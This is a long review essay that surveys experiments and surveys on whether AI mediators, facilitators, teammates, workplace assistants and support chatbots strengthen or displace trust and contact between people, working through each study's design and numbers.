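Language models let machines work with people's opinions. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which drafts group statements and chooses among them by simulating an election. On a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, it may draft 32 statements. It predicts how each member would rank them, then combines the rankings with the Schulze method, which picks the statement that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, if there is one.

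Suppose a group of five has three drafts. Two members rank A first, B second and C third, two rank them in the opposite order, and one ranks B first, then A, then C. If everyone voted only for their favourite, A and C would tie with two votes each and B would come last. But B beats both A and C head to head by three votes to two, so the machine returns B, even though only one person ranked it first. Members also rank the top drafts themselves, and a full round, including a second election after they have criticised the winner, takes about 15 minutes. Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, and report that the simulated election mattered most.

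*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), the *Science* paper that introduced the system, reports that its 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. The preference was modest. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* puts the share who preferred the machine's statements at more than 56 percent, where 50 would mean no preference. Groups were also less divided afterwards, an effect the *Science* paper did not find when people shared opinions without the mediator.

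According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), the researchers ran these experiments in April and May 2023 with a version of Chinchilla, a language model that is now very old. Today's models would probably write better statements, but the experiments measured approval of a text and changes in opinion, not trust between members. The same review notes that some groups are much less willing to accept AI mediation, so those who most distrust the other side may not take part. *Computation and Deliberation*, a *Communications of the ACM* commentary on the *Science* paper, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation, which written statements leave mostly untouched.

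### Facilitators in live discussion

Other systems join the conversation as it happens. Researchers often test them with a task called a hidden profile, in which a group can find the right answer only if its members share what each alone knows. Suppose three people are choosing among job candidates, and the best is the one rated exceptional most often. B has five exceptional ratings, and A and C have four each. Each person sees only part of every file. One sees four exceptional ratings for A but only two for B, another sees four for C and two for B, and only the third sees more for B than for the others. If they pool their information, they will choose B, but groups usually spend more time discussing what everyone already knows.

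In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) gave 281 live groups (1,475 people) a task of this kind, choosing a city for a sporting event. Groups had no facilitator, a single message urging them to share information, a human facilitator, or one running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. The AI facilitator got the least active members to participate more, and groups shared more information, but neither the human nor the AI facilitator significantly improved the final decision. Facilitation did little harm to people's attitudes towards their group, but the researchers do not report that it improved them.

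A newer system did improve decisions. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, assigned 138 groups of three strangers to discuss three candidates for a faculty job, with or without a facilitator that ran on GPT-5. The facilitator works in several steps:

1. Every ten seconds the software checks the chat for new messages.
2. If it finds one, a model scores three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how much they would help. It can summarise the discussion, nudge someone who has gone quiet, or play devil's advocate when the group is agreeing too fast.
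3. If the highest score is above 70, a second model writes the message. Otherwise the software waits.
4. Before sending, the software checks the chat again. If someone has written in the meantime, it discards the message and starts over.

The facilitator did not know the candidates' ratings, so it could not reveal the answer, and members still needed each other's information. An AI teammate that did part of the work could easily give people less reason to talk to each other.

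Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups unanimously chose the right candidate. With one, 26 of 46 did, whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. The improvement is hard to attribute to chance, but with this sample size it could be small or very large. Groups with a facilitator also wrote about 60 percent more messages agreeing to a choice.

However, people's ratings of mutual respect, the flow of discussion and how well members pooled information did not differ significantly between groups with and without the machine. The study did not measure trust between members, and they had little reason to distrust each other, since each earned a bonus only if all three chose the right candidate. It also did not test whether the facilitator would help colleagues who are competing for the same promotion.

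People preferred the facilitator that wrote to the whole group. Some of those who received private messages disliked that it "had different responses for every group member". This worry is sensible in a group where people do have something to hide from each other, because a member cannot know what the machine has told the others. One person in a group with the shared facilitator wrote that "it seemed to understand me more than my teammates did". One comment proves little, but it fits the displacement view.

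### Mediators in disputes

Disputes are a harder test because the two sides want different things and may be angry. Early attempts went badly. USC Viterbi, the University of Southern California's engineering school, describes a study in which a virtual agent named Chris was meant to help teams plan and review missions. Once conflict arose, team members engaged less with Chris and were less likely to listen to it.

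Language models do better at getting people to listen. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play an online seller in a dispute with a customer. The customer had bought a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and claimed that the wrong one had arrived, and the buyer and seller had already posted bad reviews of each other. They argued over a refund, the two reviews and apologies, with an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator or no mediator. For the AI mediator, a small version of GPT-5 rated from one to ten how much each moment called for a mediator, and the full model sent a message whenever the rating was above seven.

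Mediators knew what each side cared about most, so they could look for trades. The buyer gave 57 of 100 points to getting a refund and 14 to keeping the bad review online. Suppose a seller gives 50 points to having that review removed and 20 to refusing the refund. If neither compromises, the buyer gets 14 points from these two issues and the seller gets 20. If the seller refunds the money and the buyer removes the review, the buyer gets 57 and the seller gets 50.

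The AI mediators proposed more such trades than the human ones and reduced negative emotion significantly more, but there was only weak evidence that they were better at helping both sides gain. Less anger is not always a better result, because a mediator that calms people down quickly may leave the grievance unresolved. Hale and Gratch cite a survey in which most professional mediators said they encourage people to express emotion freely, and Jung's robot seemed useful because it brought a conflict into the open.

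A more basic limit, for trust between people, is that sellers never dealt with another person. GPT-4o always played the buyer, because the researchers wanted reliably heated disputes and many human buyers do not get angry. Sellers learned only at the end that the buyer was not human.

Another approach is to prepare people before they meet. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), 38 students prepared for a simulated quarrel between flatmates over chores, guests and quiet hours by talking to an AI or human mediator for eight to ten minutes. The researchers asked about trust in the mediator and readiness to understand the other side. That readiness is a good start, but it is not the same as trusting the flatmate. Like Hale and Gratch's sellers, the students were playing a role, so they had no real grievance to forgive or relationship to save.

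### Team members nobody recognises as AI

Facilitators and mediators have visible roles, but an AI system can also pass for an ordinary member of the group. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) put AI members into groups of three without telling the participants. The 905 people, in 572 groups, chatted for ten minutes about how to survive a crash landing in the cold, what a self-driving car should do when it must endanger either its passenger or pedestrians, or a plot for a film.

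Some groups were all human. In the others, one or two members were AI systems given a persona, a set of instructions on how to behave. The supportive persona encouraged others and looked for consensus, while the contrarian persona questioned assumptions and disagreed. Both were meant to be equally competent and to stick to the task. About every 25 seconds, an AI member read the chat and had a 50 percent chance of posting, with a limit of three messages in a row. People could barely tell the AI members from the humans. They correctly identified 31 percent of the AI members, but also mistook 28 percent of the humans for AI.

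In groups of two people and one AI, the contrarian persona lowered psychological safety by 0.67 standard deviations compared with all-human groups. About three quarters of the people in all-human groups felt safer than the average person in a group with the contrarian. Raters who did not know which groups contained AI judged the discussion to be worse with the contrarian persona and better with the supportive one. But people in groups with the supportive persona felt no safer than those in all-human groups. Safety scores were already fairly high, so they had more room to fall than to rise.

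People who had argued with a contrarian in the survival task did, however, improve their own answers more than people from all-human groups. Córdova's facilitator also played devil's advocate, apparently without reducing members' respect for each other. It objected only when a group was agreeing too fast, and everyone knew it was a machine. Yan's contrarian objected throughout and passed for a person. Either difference could explain the contrast, and an experiment that varied them separately would be useful to designers of such systems.

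Of everything the language-model experiments measured, psychological safety was closest to trust between people, but the questionnaire asked about the team as a whole. The team members were named Kevin, Stuart and Bob. If Kevin was a contrarian AI, Stuart might well have said it was not safe to take a risk on this team and still thought well of Bob. The raters had a similar problem because the chats they judged included the AI's messages. To find out whether Kevin had damaged trust between the other two, the researchers would have had to ask Stuart about Bob.

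Yan and colleagues doubt that disclosure alone would solve the problem, because the effects remained after they adjusted for how well people had spotted the AI. But nobody knew before the chat that a member might be a machine. People who know may discount what the machine says, as readers in other experiments discounted AI-written messages, or they may blame it, rather than each other, for the bad mood.

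### After the machine leaves

Córdova's groups met once, Yan's chatted for ten minutes, and Traeger's robot stayed until the last round. The extra talk in Traeger's groups grew as the game went on, so it was not just due to the novelty of the first few minutes. But nobody observed the same people together a day later without the machine, so we can't tell from these experiments whether the machines improved relationships or just made the meetings run better. To find out, researchers would have to remove the machine from established teams and keep observing them.

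So far, the hopeful view rests on good evidence that a machine can get people to talk, share and agree more while it is there. The sceptical view fits the details better. Groups with Córdova's facilitator made better decisions without respecting each other more, and Shirado and Christakis's players solved their puzzle faster but liked their neighbours less. These results only weakly support the sceptical view, because strangers in a short chat have little chance to learn about each other's goodwill, with or without a machine. The evidence for displacement is even weaker: Córdova and colleagues warn that groups could get used to a facilitator and lose the ability to organise themselves, but their single meetings were far too short to show this.

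## Do colleagues turn to each other less when they work with AI?

Most AI systems at work draft reports, check spreadsheets or answer questions that an employee would otherwise have asked a colleague, rather than mediate or facilitate. The displacement view predicts that employees with such a system will ask each other for less help within weeks, starting with easy questions, and that newcomers will know their colleagues less well a year later. If machines can build trust between people, employees should spend the time they save on each other. The sceptical view makes no prediction about whether colleagues will talk more or less. It implies that an AI system can change how often they talk without telling them anything about each other's goodwill, so more contact would not prove more trust.

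Very few studies have measured both contact and trust, which accounts for part of the disagreement between them.

### Asking the machine first

Asking a colleague for help takes a little trust. A programmer who asks how the billing system works may look incompetent or end up owing a favour. Asking a chatbot avoids both risks. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether using a chatbot makes people less inclined to ask a colleague afterwards.

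The participants were 248 American office workers who already used AI at work several times a week. Each imagined preparing a presentation due the same day and read ten short scenarios. In eight of them they had used an AI assistant, and in the other two they had worked without it. In the scenarios, they were looking for information, brainstorming, checking a draft or seeking reassurance about their own view of a project. After each one, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they would value, seek and use feedback from a named colleague, such as Sam.

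People who imagined using AI were, on average, 0.24 points less inclined to turn to Sam and 0.25 points less comfortable involving Sam at all. The drop was largest for brainstorming (0.41 points), followed by checking a draft (0.26). It was too small to distinguish from zero for reassurance and finding information. One participant explained, "I can work with the AI to get what I need."

Participants were least interested in a colleague's help with simple factual questions, with or without AI, so there may have been less for AI to displace there, even though the displacement view predicts that those questions would go first. If the pattern holds outside imagined scenarios, AI mostly displaces the conversations in which colleagues learn how each other thinks. Smashing Magazine's *The “Bug-Free” Workforce* (2026) gives examples of conversations that could be lost, such as a two-minute chat that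 turns into twenty minutes at a whiteboard, or a quick question that reveals a basic misunderstanding.

In half of the AI scenarios, the assistant worked in a shared space where colleagues could read the exchange, and in the other half only the participant could see it. Willingness to ask was 0.31 points lower with private use. Given the average loss of 0.24, this implies a loss of about 0.09 with shared use and 0.39 with private use. Participants said that in a shared space Sam would already know the background and could see that they had tried. One added that colleagues "already know that I'm using AI", which is a relief given how harshly managers judge workers whose AI use they discover. It made no reliable difference whether the AI helped with the task or did all of it, or whether it knew the company's own documents.

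These are intentions towards an imaginary colleague, Sam. Chow and colleagues also excluded people who distrusted AI tools. Those people might have gone to Sam whatever the assistant had told them.

Surveys of real teams point the same way. Kate Niederhoffer, Kristina Rapuano, Alex Liebscher, Alexi Robichaux and Jeffrey Hancock surveyed more than a thousand desk workers in 20 industries for *Harvard Business Review* in October 2026. Werdmuller (2026) reports in *AI can weaken relationships between people* that trust and coordination were at least 20 percent lower where workers asked AI instead of a teammate. BetterUp, a coaching company that Robichaux co-founded and where Niederhoffer is chief scientist, stands to gain if employers worry about how their staff get on.

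*AI Is Making the Workplace More Productive — and Less Social* (2026) reports that Cisco, the network equipment maker, found that its most active AI users trusted their teams less than occasional users did. *Why AI-Empowered Teams Cooperate Less* reports on a KPMG and University of Melbourne survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, in which half of employees said they used AI instead of collaborating with colleagues.

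This evidence doesn't show whether distrust or AI use came first. Someone with unhelpful teammates has a good reason to ask a chatbot. Suppose AI has no effect on trust, and 40 of 100 employees distrust their team while 60 trust it. If three quarters of the distrustful and one quarter of the trusting ask AI first, 45 people ask AI first and 30 of them, or 67 percent, distrust their team. Among the other 55, only 10 do, or 18 percent. A survey would find this large gap even though AI didn't cause it. Researchers could measure how much of the real gap arises this way by following the same people from before they had AI.

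### When the AI joins the conversation

Employees usually consult an AI assistant on their own, but an AI teammate talks in front of the whole group. Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, studied such a teammate in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (2026), which SmarterArticles describes in *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026). Small groups of students had about 18 minutes of text chat to decide whether to send rescuers after a climber stranded near a summit with a storm coming. Midway through, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings.

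Seventeen teams had three students. The other 16 had two students and an AI system called "Clever Lamarr", which ran on a small Google model and had instructions to behave like a teammate. It talked more than anyone else in all 16 teams and contributed the least new information.

The researchers used software to measure how much each student's messages took up what teammates had said. This score, called responsivity, was about a third lower for students in teams with the AI than for those in all-student teams (0.065 against 0.098 on average). Students working with the AI also got less response to their remarks. They thought influence was shared less equally, and their sense of belonging was lower (4.58 against 5.27), though the difference in belonging was borderline statistically significant. The gap was there at the start and did not widen.

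In this comparison, the team with the AI had one student fewer, so each student had one human partner instead of two and less human conversation to respond to, whether or not a machine was also talking. Comparing three students with and without an added AI would have kept the number of people the same. The missing student may not explain the whole difference, however. Yan and colleagues also replaced one member of a three-person group with an AI, and people who worked with their supportive AI felt as safe in the team as people in all-human groups. But Yan and colleagues did not measure how people responded to each other.

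Graffius (2026) objects in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* that the experiment tested only one chatty persona and never varied how much it talked. Students did feel less valued when the AI took up more of the conversation (a correlation of −0.52), but with only 16 teams, the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to about −0.8. Córdova and colleagues built a facilitator that sent a message only when the software rated it useful enough. An AI teammate that held back in the same way might leave people more room to talk to each other.

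Still, other teams show a similar pattern. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), people steering a simulated craft with an AI pilot talked less often and more briefly than people in all-human teams, while the AI talked more than its human teammates. The gap was clearest when the task got harder. In *Coordinating Minds*, a randomised trial, students in all-human teams reported learning more from each other and considering everyone's ideas more fully, while students in teams with an AI reported more agreement on the final answer.

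Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, paired 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent to write and illustrate advertisements for a think tank. Each pair had 40 minutes and a shared screen that both partners could edit. Participants did not know beforehand which kind of partner they had. The agent ran on GPT-4o in October 2024, so they were working with a much weaker system than today's.

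People sent 56 percent more messages to the AI than to a human partner. A larger share of the messages to the AI was about the task, and a smaller share was social or emotional. Human pairs exchanged remarks like "Sorry for the delay! Had to grab coffee", while people with an AI partner tended to give it orders. But because they sent more messages overall, they still sent the AI more social or emotional ones, roughly 16 per person compared with 13 to a human partner, as calculated from the published differences.

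Social messages seem to have helped productivity only between people. In human pairs, people whose share of social messages was 10 percentage points higher submitted about 0.4 more advertisements, on an average of around four. With an AI partner, people who chatted more were slightly less productive. These are correlations, and pairs who get on well may both chat and work more. Still, people who work with AI all day have a reason to drop the small talk, and some may then chat less with their colleagues too. Ju and Aral could not test that, since nobody in the AI condition had a human partner to return to.

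Another problem was that only 57 percent of people paired with a human correctly said afterwards that their partner was human; the rest thought it was an AI or were undecided. When any teammate might be an AI, some people will treat a human colleague as one.

### Workplaces where contact grew

Results from companies that gave their staff AI for months look quite different. *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* (Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. Some teams, chosen at random, got an AI assistant with access to the company's own documents, while others worked as before. After three months, employees with the assistant had more connections with colleagues and exchanged knowledge with them more often than employees without it.

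The researchers had predicted this for two reasons. An assistant that takes over routine work leaves more time for other people, as Workday and other sellers of AI say they hope. It can also make its user a better person to ask. A support engineer who can quickly find out how the firm fixed a fault three years ago will soon get more questions about old faults. Specialists such as technical support staff did become more central as sources of knowledge than sales staff and other generalists, while the generalists had the largest gain in completed projects.

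The second reason makes it harder to compare users with non-users, because every question one colleague asks is a question another receives. For example, a firm might have ten employees with the assistant and ten without, who each used to ask and receive ten questions a week. The users now ask only six each. The non-users still ask ten each but send more of them to the users, so each user receives twelve and each non-user four. A user now takes part in 18 exchanges a week and a non-user in 14, which makes the users look better connected, even though both took part in 20 before and the firm's total number of questions has fallen.

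The results sound better than that, since Büchsenschuss and colleagues describe the users' connections as expanding. But the gain might not be the same in a firm where everyone has the assistant, because no one would need to go through a colleague to get information from it.

A larger study tested Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, in a six-month trial that randomly assigned access among more than 7,000 workers at 66 firms (Dillon et al., 2025, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*). *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), which covers the same trial, reports that workers who used Copilot spent half an hour less reading email each week and finished documents 12 percent faster. They also opened other people's documents more often.

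The time workers spent in meetings did not fall. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* suggests this is because an assistant that transcribes and summarises meetings makes them more useful, so people may hold shorter ones or move more of their work into them. Reading email faster also does not mean writing to fewer people. The trial therefore provides no sign that workers withdrew from each other, or that they spent the time they saved with each other.

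Dillon and colleagues also checked whether Copilot changed work habits more when a worker's closest colleagues had it too. They identified those colleagues from shared emails, meetings and documents, and compared workers with many Copilot users among them to workers with few. The differences were not statistically significant. But for half of the workers, fewer than 12 percent of their close colleagues had Copilot, so they worked mostly with people who didn't have it. Habits might change more if whole teams had Copilot.

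AI also gives colleagues something to talk about. Workers interviewed for *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) chatted about what they had discovered about AI tools, and some teams discussed them in weekly meetings. One woman regularly checked her AI-assisted work with a supervisor who did not like AI himself. Much of this talk will probably fade as people get used to the tools, as it largely did with email.

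Loneliness may also lead people to seek each other out. Chow and colleagues cite research in which employees who used AI a lot were lonelier, slept worse and drank more, but also helped their colleagues more. Using AI seemed to make them miss company. If so, some of the extra contact at work could be a reaction to the company they lost by working with AI, and the number of conversations would be a poor measure of how lonely employees are.

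### What a colleague still adds

An employer's decision to put one person or two on a job affects contact between colleagues more than an individual's decision to skip a question. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) tested what a second person contributes when AI is available in *The Cybernetic Teammate*. In 2024, 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day developing product ideas for their own business units. They were randomly assigned to work alone or with a partner, and with or without an assistant built on GPT-4, now an old model. Each pair had one researcher and one person from the commercial side, who worked together over video.

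| | Quality of the solution | Increase in positive emotions | Solutions in the top 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, without AI | 0 (baseline) | 0 (baseline) | 5.8% |
| Pair, without AI | 0.24 | 0.27 | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | 0.37 | 0.46 | 7.7% |
| Pair, with AI | 0.39 | 0.64 | 15.0% |

The columns for quality and emotions are in standard deviations above people who worked alone without AI. Adding a colleague improved the average solution by 0.24 without AI but by only 0.02 with it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues use these figures to make a rough estimate of how much of the AI's benefit replaced a colleague's help. AI raised the quality of pairs' solutions by about 0.15 and of individuals' solutions by 0.37, so about 40 percent of the individuals' gain came from help that a pair could also use, and the remaining 60 percent replaced what a colleague would have provided. The researchers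 call this estimate indicative because individuals and pairs used the AI differently.

A manager who cares about average quality could conclude that one employee with AI is enough, and two colleagues would then stop working together without either of them choosing to. But pairs with AI were about twice as likely as individuals with AI to produce a solution in the top tenth, although that gap narrowly missed statistical significance. Pairs without AI were the best at judging their own ideas. They chose the best of their five about half the time, compared with 37 percent for people with AI. The researchers suspect that an AI tends to agree with its user when a colleague would object.

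People who worked with AI reported more enthusiasm and energy, with or without a human partner. Those who worked alone with AI gained at least as much as people who had a colleague but no AI, and people with both gained most. The study measured mood during one day with a new tool and did not cover whether partners trusted each other or kept in touch. Procter & Gamble had given money to Harvard Business School, which helped fund the research, though the researchers kept their independence.

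Without AI, a pair's solution tended to be either very technical or very commercial, probably because one partner had got their way. With AI, solutions were spread more evenly between the two extremes. The AI may have helped the quieter partner make their case in terms the other understood, or both partners may have accepted a compromise the AI proposed. Only the first would give the partners more respect for each other's expertise. Recordings of who persuaded whom could show which happened.

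In an older laboratory study by Dell'Acqua and others, teams performed worse at a game when an AI system replaced one member, even though the AI played better than the people did. The researchers attributed the drop to lower trust and poor coordination. Language models have since removed part of the problem, because a player who cannot guess what the AI is about to do can now ask it. Neither study measured trust between the people on the team, which is different from coordination with a machine.

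### Words and opinions that spread

Working with AI could also change what colleagues say to each other, which counting conversations would miss. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) tested for this in two randomised experiments. In one, people answered customer complaints using ChatGPT, which had been instructed to be either empathic or formal, and a person then interviewed them face to face about the work. Colleagues who have done the same job share some vocabulary anyway, so the researchers looked for the AI's words beyond those the task itself would produce. People kept using these words in the interview, when the AI was no longer there.

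In the other experiment, teams of three or four solved a problem with an AI assistant that spoke aloud. The researchers varied how helpful it was and how human it sounded. They recorded which topics a team discussed and when, asked members how similarly they understood the task, and counted pronouns, which earlier research had linked to trust and closeness in groups. The assistant affected all of these, even among people who did not trust it much.

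Such effects could help or harm a team. Colleagues who use the same terms misunderstand each other less, but a team that talks about whatever the assistant mentions may overlook information that only one member has. The pronoun count is also a weak sign of closeness, because people who have picked up a machine's way of speaking may say "we" more often without being more willing to cover for each other.

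Opinions of the machine also spread. Duan and colleagues (2025) studied how trust or distrust in an AI teammate passes between the people on a team, and Coleman's account of advisers suggests why it would. Suppose a nurse mentions that the new scheduling assistant has double-booked a patient. The other nurses trust their colleague, so they consider the assistant less reliable without having seen an error themselves. If each then repeats the story, they may mistake it for several independent reports, as the sociology professors at Columbia did with their students' reputations.

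This kind of contagion concerns trust in the AI, but it depends on trust between people. Team members who no longer talk to each other cannot warn each other about a bad tool. The AI can also damage trust between colleagues. Someone who vouched for the AI loses credibility when it fails, like the neighbour in Coleman's example who recommended a farmer. If half a team relies on the AI and the other half checks everything it does, those who check may start to doubt their colleagues' judgement. Riedl and colleagues cite earlier research in which coordination suffered when one member adapted easily to an AI and another resisted it.

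### Why the studies disagree

The studies' findings conflict much less when grouped by how long the studies lasted, what role the AI had and what the researchers measured.

| Study | Setting and length | Place of the AI | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues | Imagined scenarios, about 20 minutes | Private or shared tool | Willingness to ask a colleague | Lower, mainly with private use |
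| Niederhoffer and colleagues | Survey of desk workers | Asked instead of a teammate | Reported trust and coordination | Lower |
| Nixon and colleagues | Student chat, 18 minutes | Member of the team | Responses to teammates, belonging | Lower, with one student fewer |
| Ju and Aral | Online task, 40 minutes | Only partner | Messages to the partner | More messages, a smaller share of them social |
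| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Company workshop, one day | Tool for one person or a pair | Quality of work, mood | A colleague adds less to average quality |
| Büchsenschuss and colleagues | One firm, three months | Assistant with company knowledge | Place in networks | More contact for users |
| Dillon and colleagues | 66 firms, six months | Assistant in office software | Time on email and in meetings | Less email, meetings unchanged |
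| Riedl and colleagues | Experiments with customer complaints and team problem-solving | Text tool for one person, or voice assistant for a team | Shared words, attention and pronouns | The AI's words carried over into talk between people |

Contact between colleagues fell, or people expected it to fall, in single sessions and surveys, but it held steady or grew in workplaces over several months. A laboratory chat has a fixed length, so the more of it an AI takes up, the less time people have to talk to each other. In an office, someone who finishes a report early can use the spare time to talk to a colleague. Chow's participants had no spare time, because every scenario included a presentation due that day.

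People who use an assistant may also ask others less while being asked more. Chow and colleagues measured only asking, but a person's position in a network depends on both. That would explain why their result differs from the firm's, at least until everyone has the assistant.

The studies in companies measure time, messages and connections, which don't show whether colleagues would admit a mistake to each other or share a good idea. Trust and belonging are measured only in the surveys, which cannot separate cause from effect, and in short sessions with strangers. *Collaboration Signatures* (2026) also lists research linking the move to remote and hybrid work, years before most offices had a chatbot, with networks that were more static and divided. A company that compares its staff now with its staff in 2019 would therefore blame AI for changes that began with remote work.

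A better trial would give an assistant to some whole teams for a year and not to others, and record who asks whom for what. At the end, team members would play a trust game with each other without the assistants, and researchers would compare people who joined during the year with those who had been there longer. Senders would need to know which colleague they were paired with, because an anonymous game would only test what they think of the firm.

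So far, the results support the displacement view on one point, that people with AI are less inclined to take certain questions to a colleague, especially when they use it privately. They do not support its larger claim that colleagues see less of each other. Time in meetings did not fall in the six-month Copilot trial, and contact grew over three months at the technology services firm. The extra contact may encourage advocates of the hopeful view, but the experiment there measured networks and output, not trust, so the sceptical view remains untested in the workplaces where it would be easiest to refute.

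## Do people seek less support from others once a machine offers it?

Telling a friend about a divorce or a debt usually takes more trust than asking a colleague a question. People avoid most of the risk in both cases by turning to a chatbot, but friends lose a chance to show they can be trusted if nobody confides in them.

If machines take the place of other people, those who can confide in a chatbot should turn to friends and family less, and see less of them. If machines can build trust between people, someone who has discussed a quarrel with a chatbot should find it easier to make up with the other person. On the sceptical view, people may find a chatbot comforting but will learn nothing from it about who would support them.

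In a YouGov poll reported in The Next Web's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people's relationships* (2026), 13 percent of American adults said they had told a chatbot something that no person knew. The poll does not show how many of them would otherwise have told a friend.

### Fear of being judged

Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, attribute part of the appeal of AI support to a fear of being judged. In six studies with 3,341 people, participants received support from an AI or a person after a minor hurt, such as a rude remark. Those supported by an AI worried less about what it thought of them and felt better afterwards, whether the comparison was with a coworker or a stranger. Participants also expected little empathy from a machine, so its kind replies pleasantly surprised them. The researchers measured these reactions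 right after the conversation, and the surprise may wear off as people get used to such replies.

People may fear judgement more than they need to. Raveendhran and Foulk cite research in which people who needed support underestimated how willing others were to give it. An experiment that assigned people a human listener they had not asked for provides a way to check whether this fear is excessive.

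### Five minutes with a stranger or an AI

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey and two experiments with 1,951 people in all. Participants recalled a strong emotional experience from the past month, rated what it would be like to share it with an AI and with another participant, and said which they would prefer. In the experiments, the researchers then randomly assigned each person an AI or human partner, regardless of their preference, and told them which they had before a five-minute text chat. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and it had the same instructions as the human listeners, to be supportive and empathetic.

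Between 63 and 76 percent of participants preferred the AI, depending on the study. On average they expected a person to be more supportive, but also more judgmental.

Of the 944 people who shared an experience in the experiments, those who had chosen the AI and got it found the conversation more empathetic and satisfying than any other group did. People who had wanted a person but got the AI rated its empathy about the same as others rated a human listener's. A language model scored the AI's replies as equally empathetic in both groups, so the difference in their ratings came from what they had wanted. The AI would have compared much less well with an old friend than with these human listeners, who were untrained strangers and wrote about 15 words at a time, compared with 57 for the AI.

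The researchers then asked participants whether they would choose an AI or a human stranger the next time they had something to share. Of those who had just talked to an AI, 70.1 percent chose the AI, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person. This gap appeared regardless of which partner people had originally wanted. Shi and colleagues conclude that people who happen upon AI support will become more likely to seek it again.

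The published group sizes suggest that the gap arose mostly because people who talked to a human became less likely to prefer AI. Among them, the share who preferred AI fell from 62.2 to 45.5 percent. Among those who talked to the AI, 67.7 percent had chosen it before the conversation, and that share rose by only about 2 points. The comparison is rough because the second question was about a future experience and no group went without a conversation.

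The ratings fit this reading. After talking to a person, participants rated human listeners as 1.2 points less judgmental on a seven-point scale than they had expected, while the AI's rating improved by 0.5 points. People who had chosen a human listener did get less emotional support than they had hoped for. Still, someone who takes every problem to a chatbot won't learn that strangers are less judgmental than they seem.

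### A month of daily conversations

A preference stated right after a chat may not last, so Shi and colleagues also report a 28-day trial they ran with OpenAI. Its 981 participants talked to ChatGPT, which used GPT-4o at the time, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics (such as what they were most grateful for), non-personal topics (such as history and technology), or any topic they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whom they would prefer to talk to about personal issues, and they could name both a chatbot and a person.

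| Daily topic | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a person, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

When participants discussed personal topics with the chatbot, their preference for a person dropped by 10.3 percentage points and their preference for an AI rose by 11.6 points. Neither changed much when they discussed non-personal topics. Everyone in the trial talked to the chatbot every day, so the difference comes from what they talked about, and the trial cannot show how they would have changed without a chatbot.

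These are stated preferences, and nobody checked whom participants turned to. Someone who chose "chatbot" on the last day may still have called a relative when something went wrong. Even in the group with personal topics, 72 percent still named a person. The analysis also leaves out most of the 2,539 people who enrolled, because many did not keep up the daily sessions or complete the surveys. People who disliked confiding in a chatbot were probably quicker to give up, and if so, the trial exaggerates how far people in general would shift toward chatbots.

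Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had already reported that participants in the same trial became very slightly less lonely over the month but socialised very slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. At the end, people given personal topics were a little lonelier than people who chose their own, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

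Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. But the researchers randomised the conversation topics and not how long each participant used the chatbot. Someone whose partner moves out in the second week will probably feel lonelier and also write to the chatbot for longer, without either causing the other.

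Few people set out to replace their friends with ChatGPT. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that people usually start getting emotional support from AI while using it for a task. Someone might ask for help with a tense email, mention how angry they are with a colleague, and get a sympathetic reply. The researchers therefore want laws on companion chatbots, such as the one California passed in 2025, to apply clearly to general assistants too. They also want assistants to notify users when a conversation has turned from a task to emotional support.

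### Why surveys of companion users mislead

People choose whether to use a companion app, which makes surveys of its users hard to interpret. Suppose loneliness is scored from 0 to 100, and people who install an app average 60 at the start while everyone else averages 40. If the app lowers its users' average to 55, they will still score 15 points higher than other people in a survey, and the app will seem to have made them lonelier. Surveys can also make an app look better than it is, because users it disappoints delete it and a survey of current users mostly reaches people who like it.

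Following the same people over time gives only a partial answer. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were using chatbots more intensively by then spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being. The researchers think chatbots displaced some of that contact. But they measured time with people only in the second survey, so it is equally possible that people with little company turned to chatbots.

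Another problem is that 743 people are missing from the second survey. Heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. If contented heavy users were the most likely to drop out, heavy use would look worse among those who remained than it really was. Zhang and colleagues were able to correct only for the differences they had measured.

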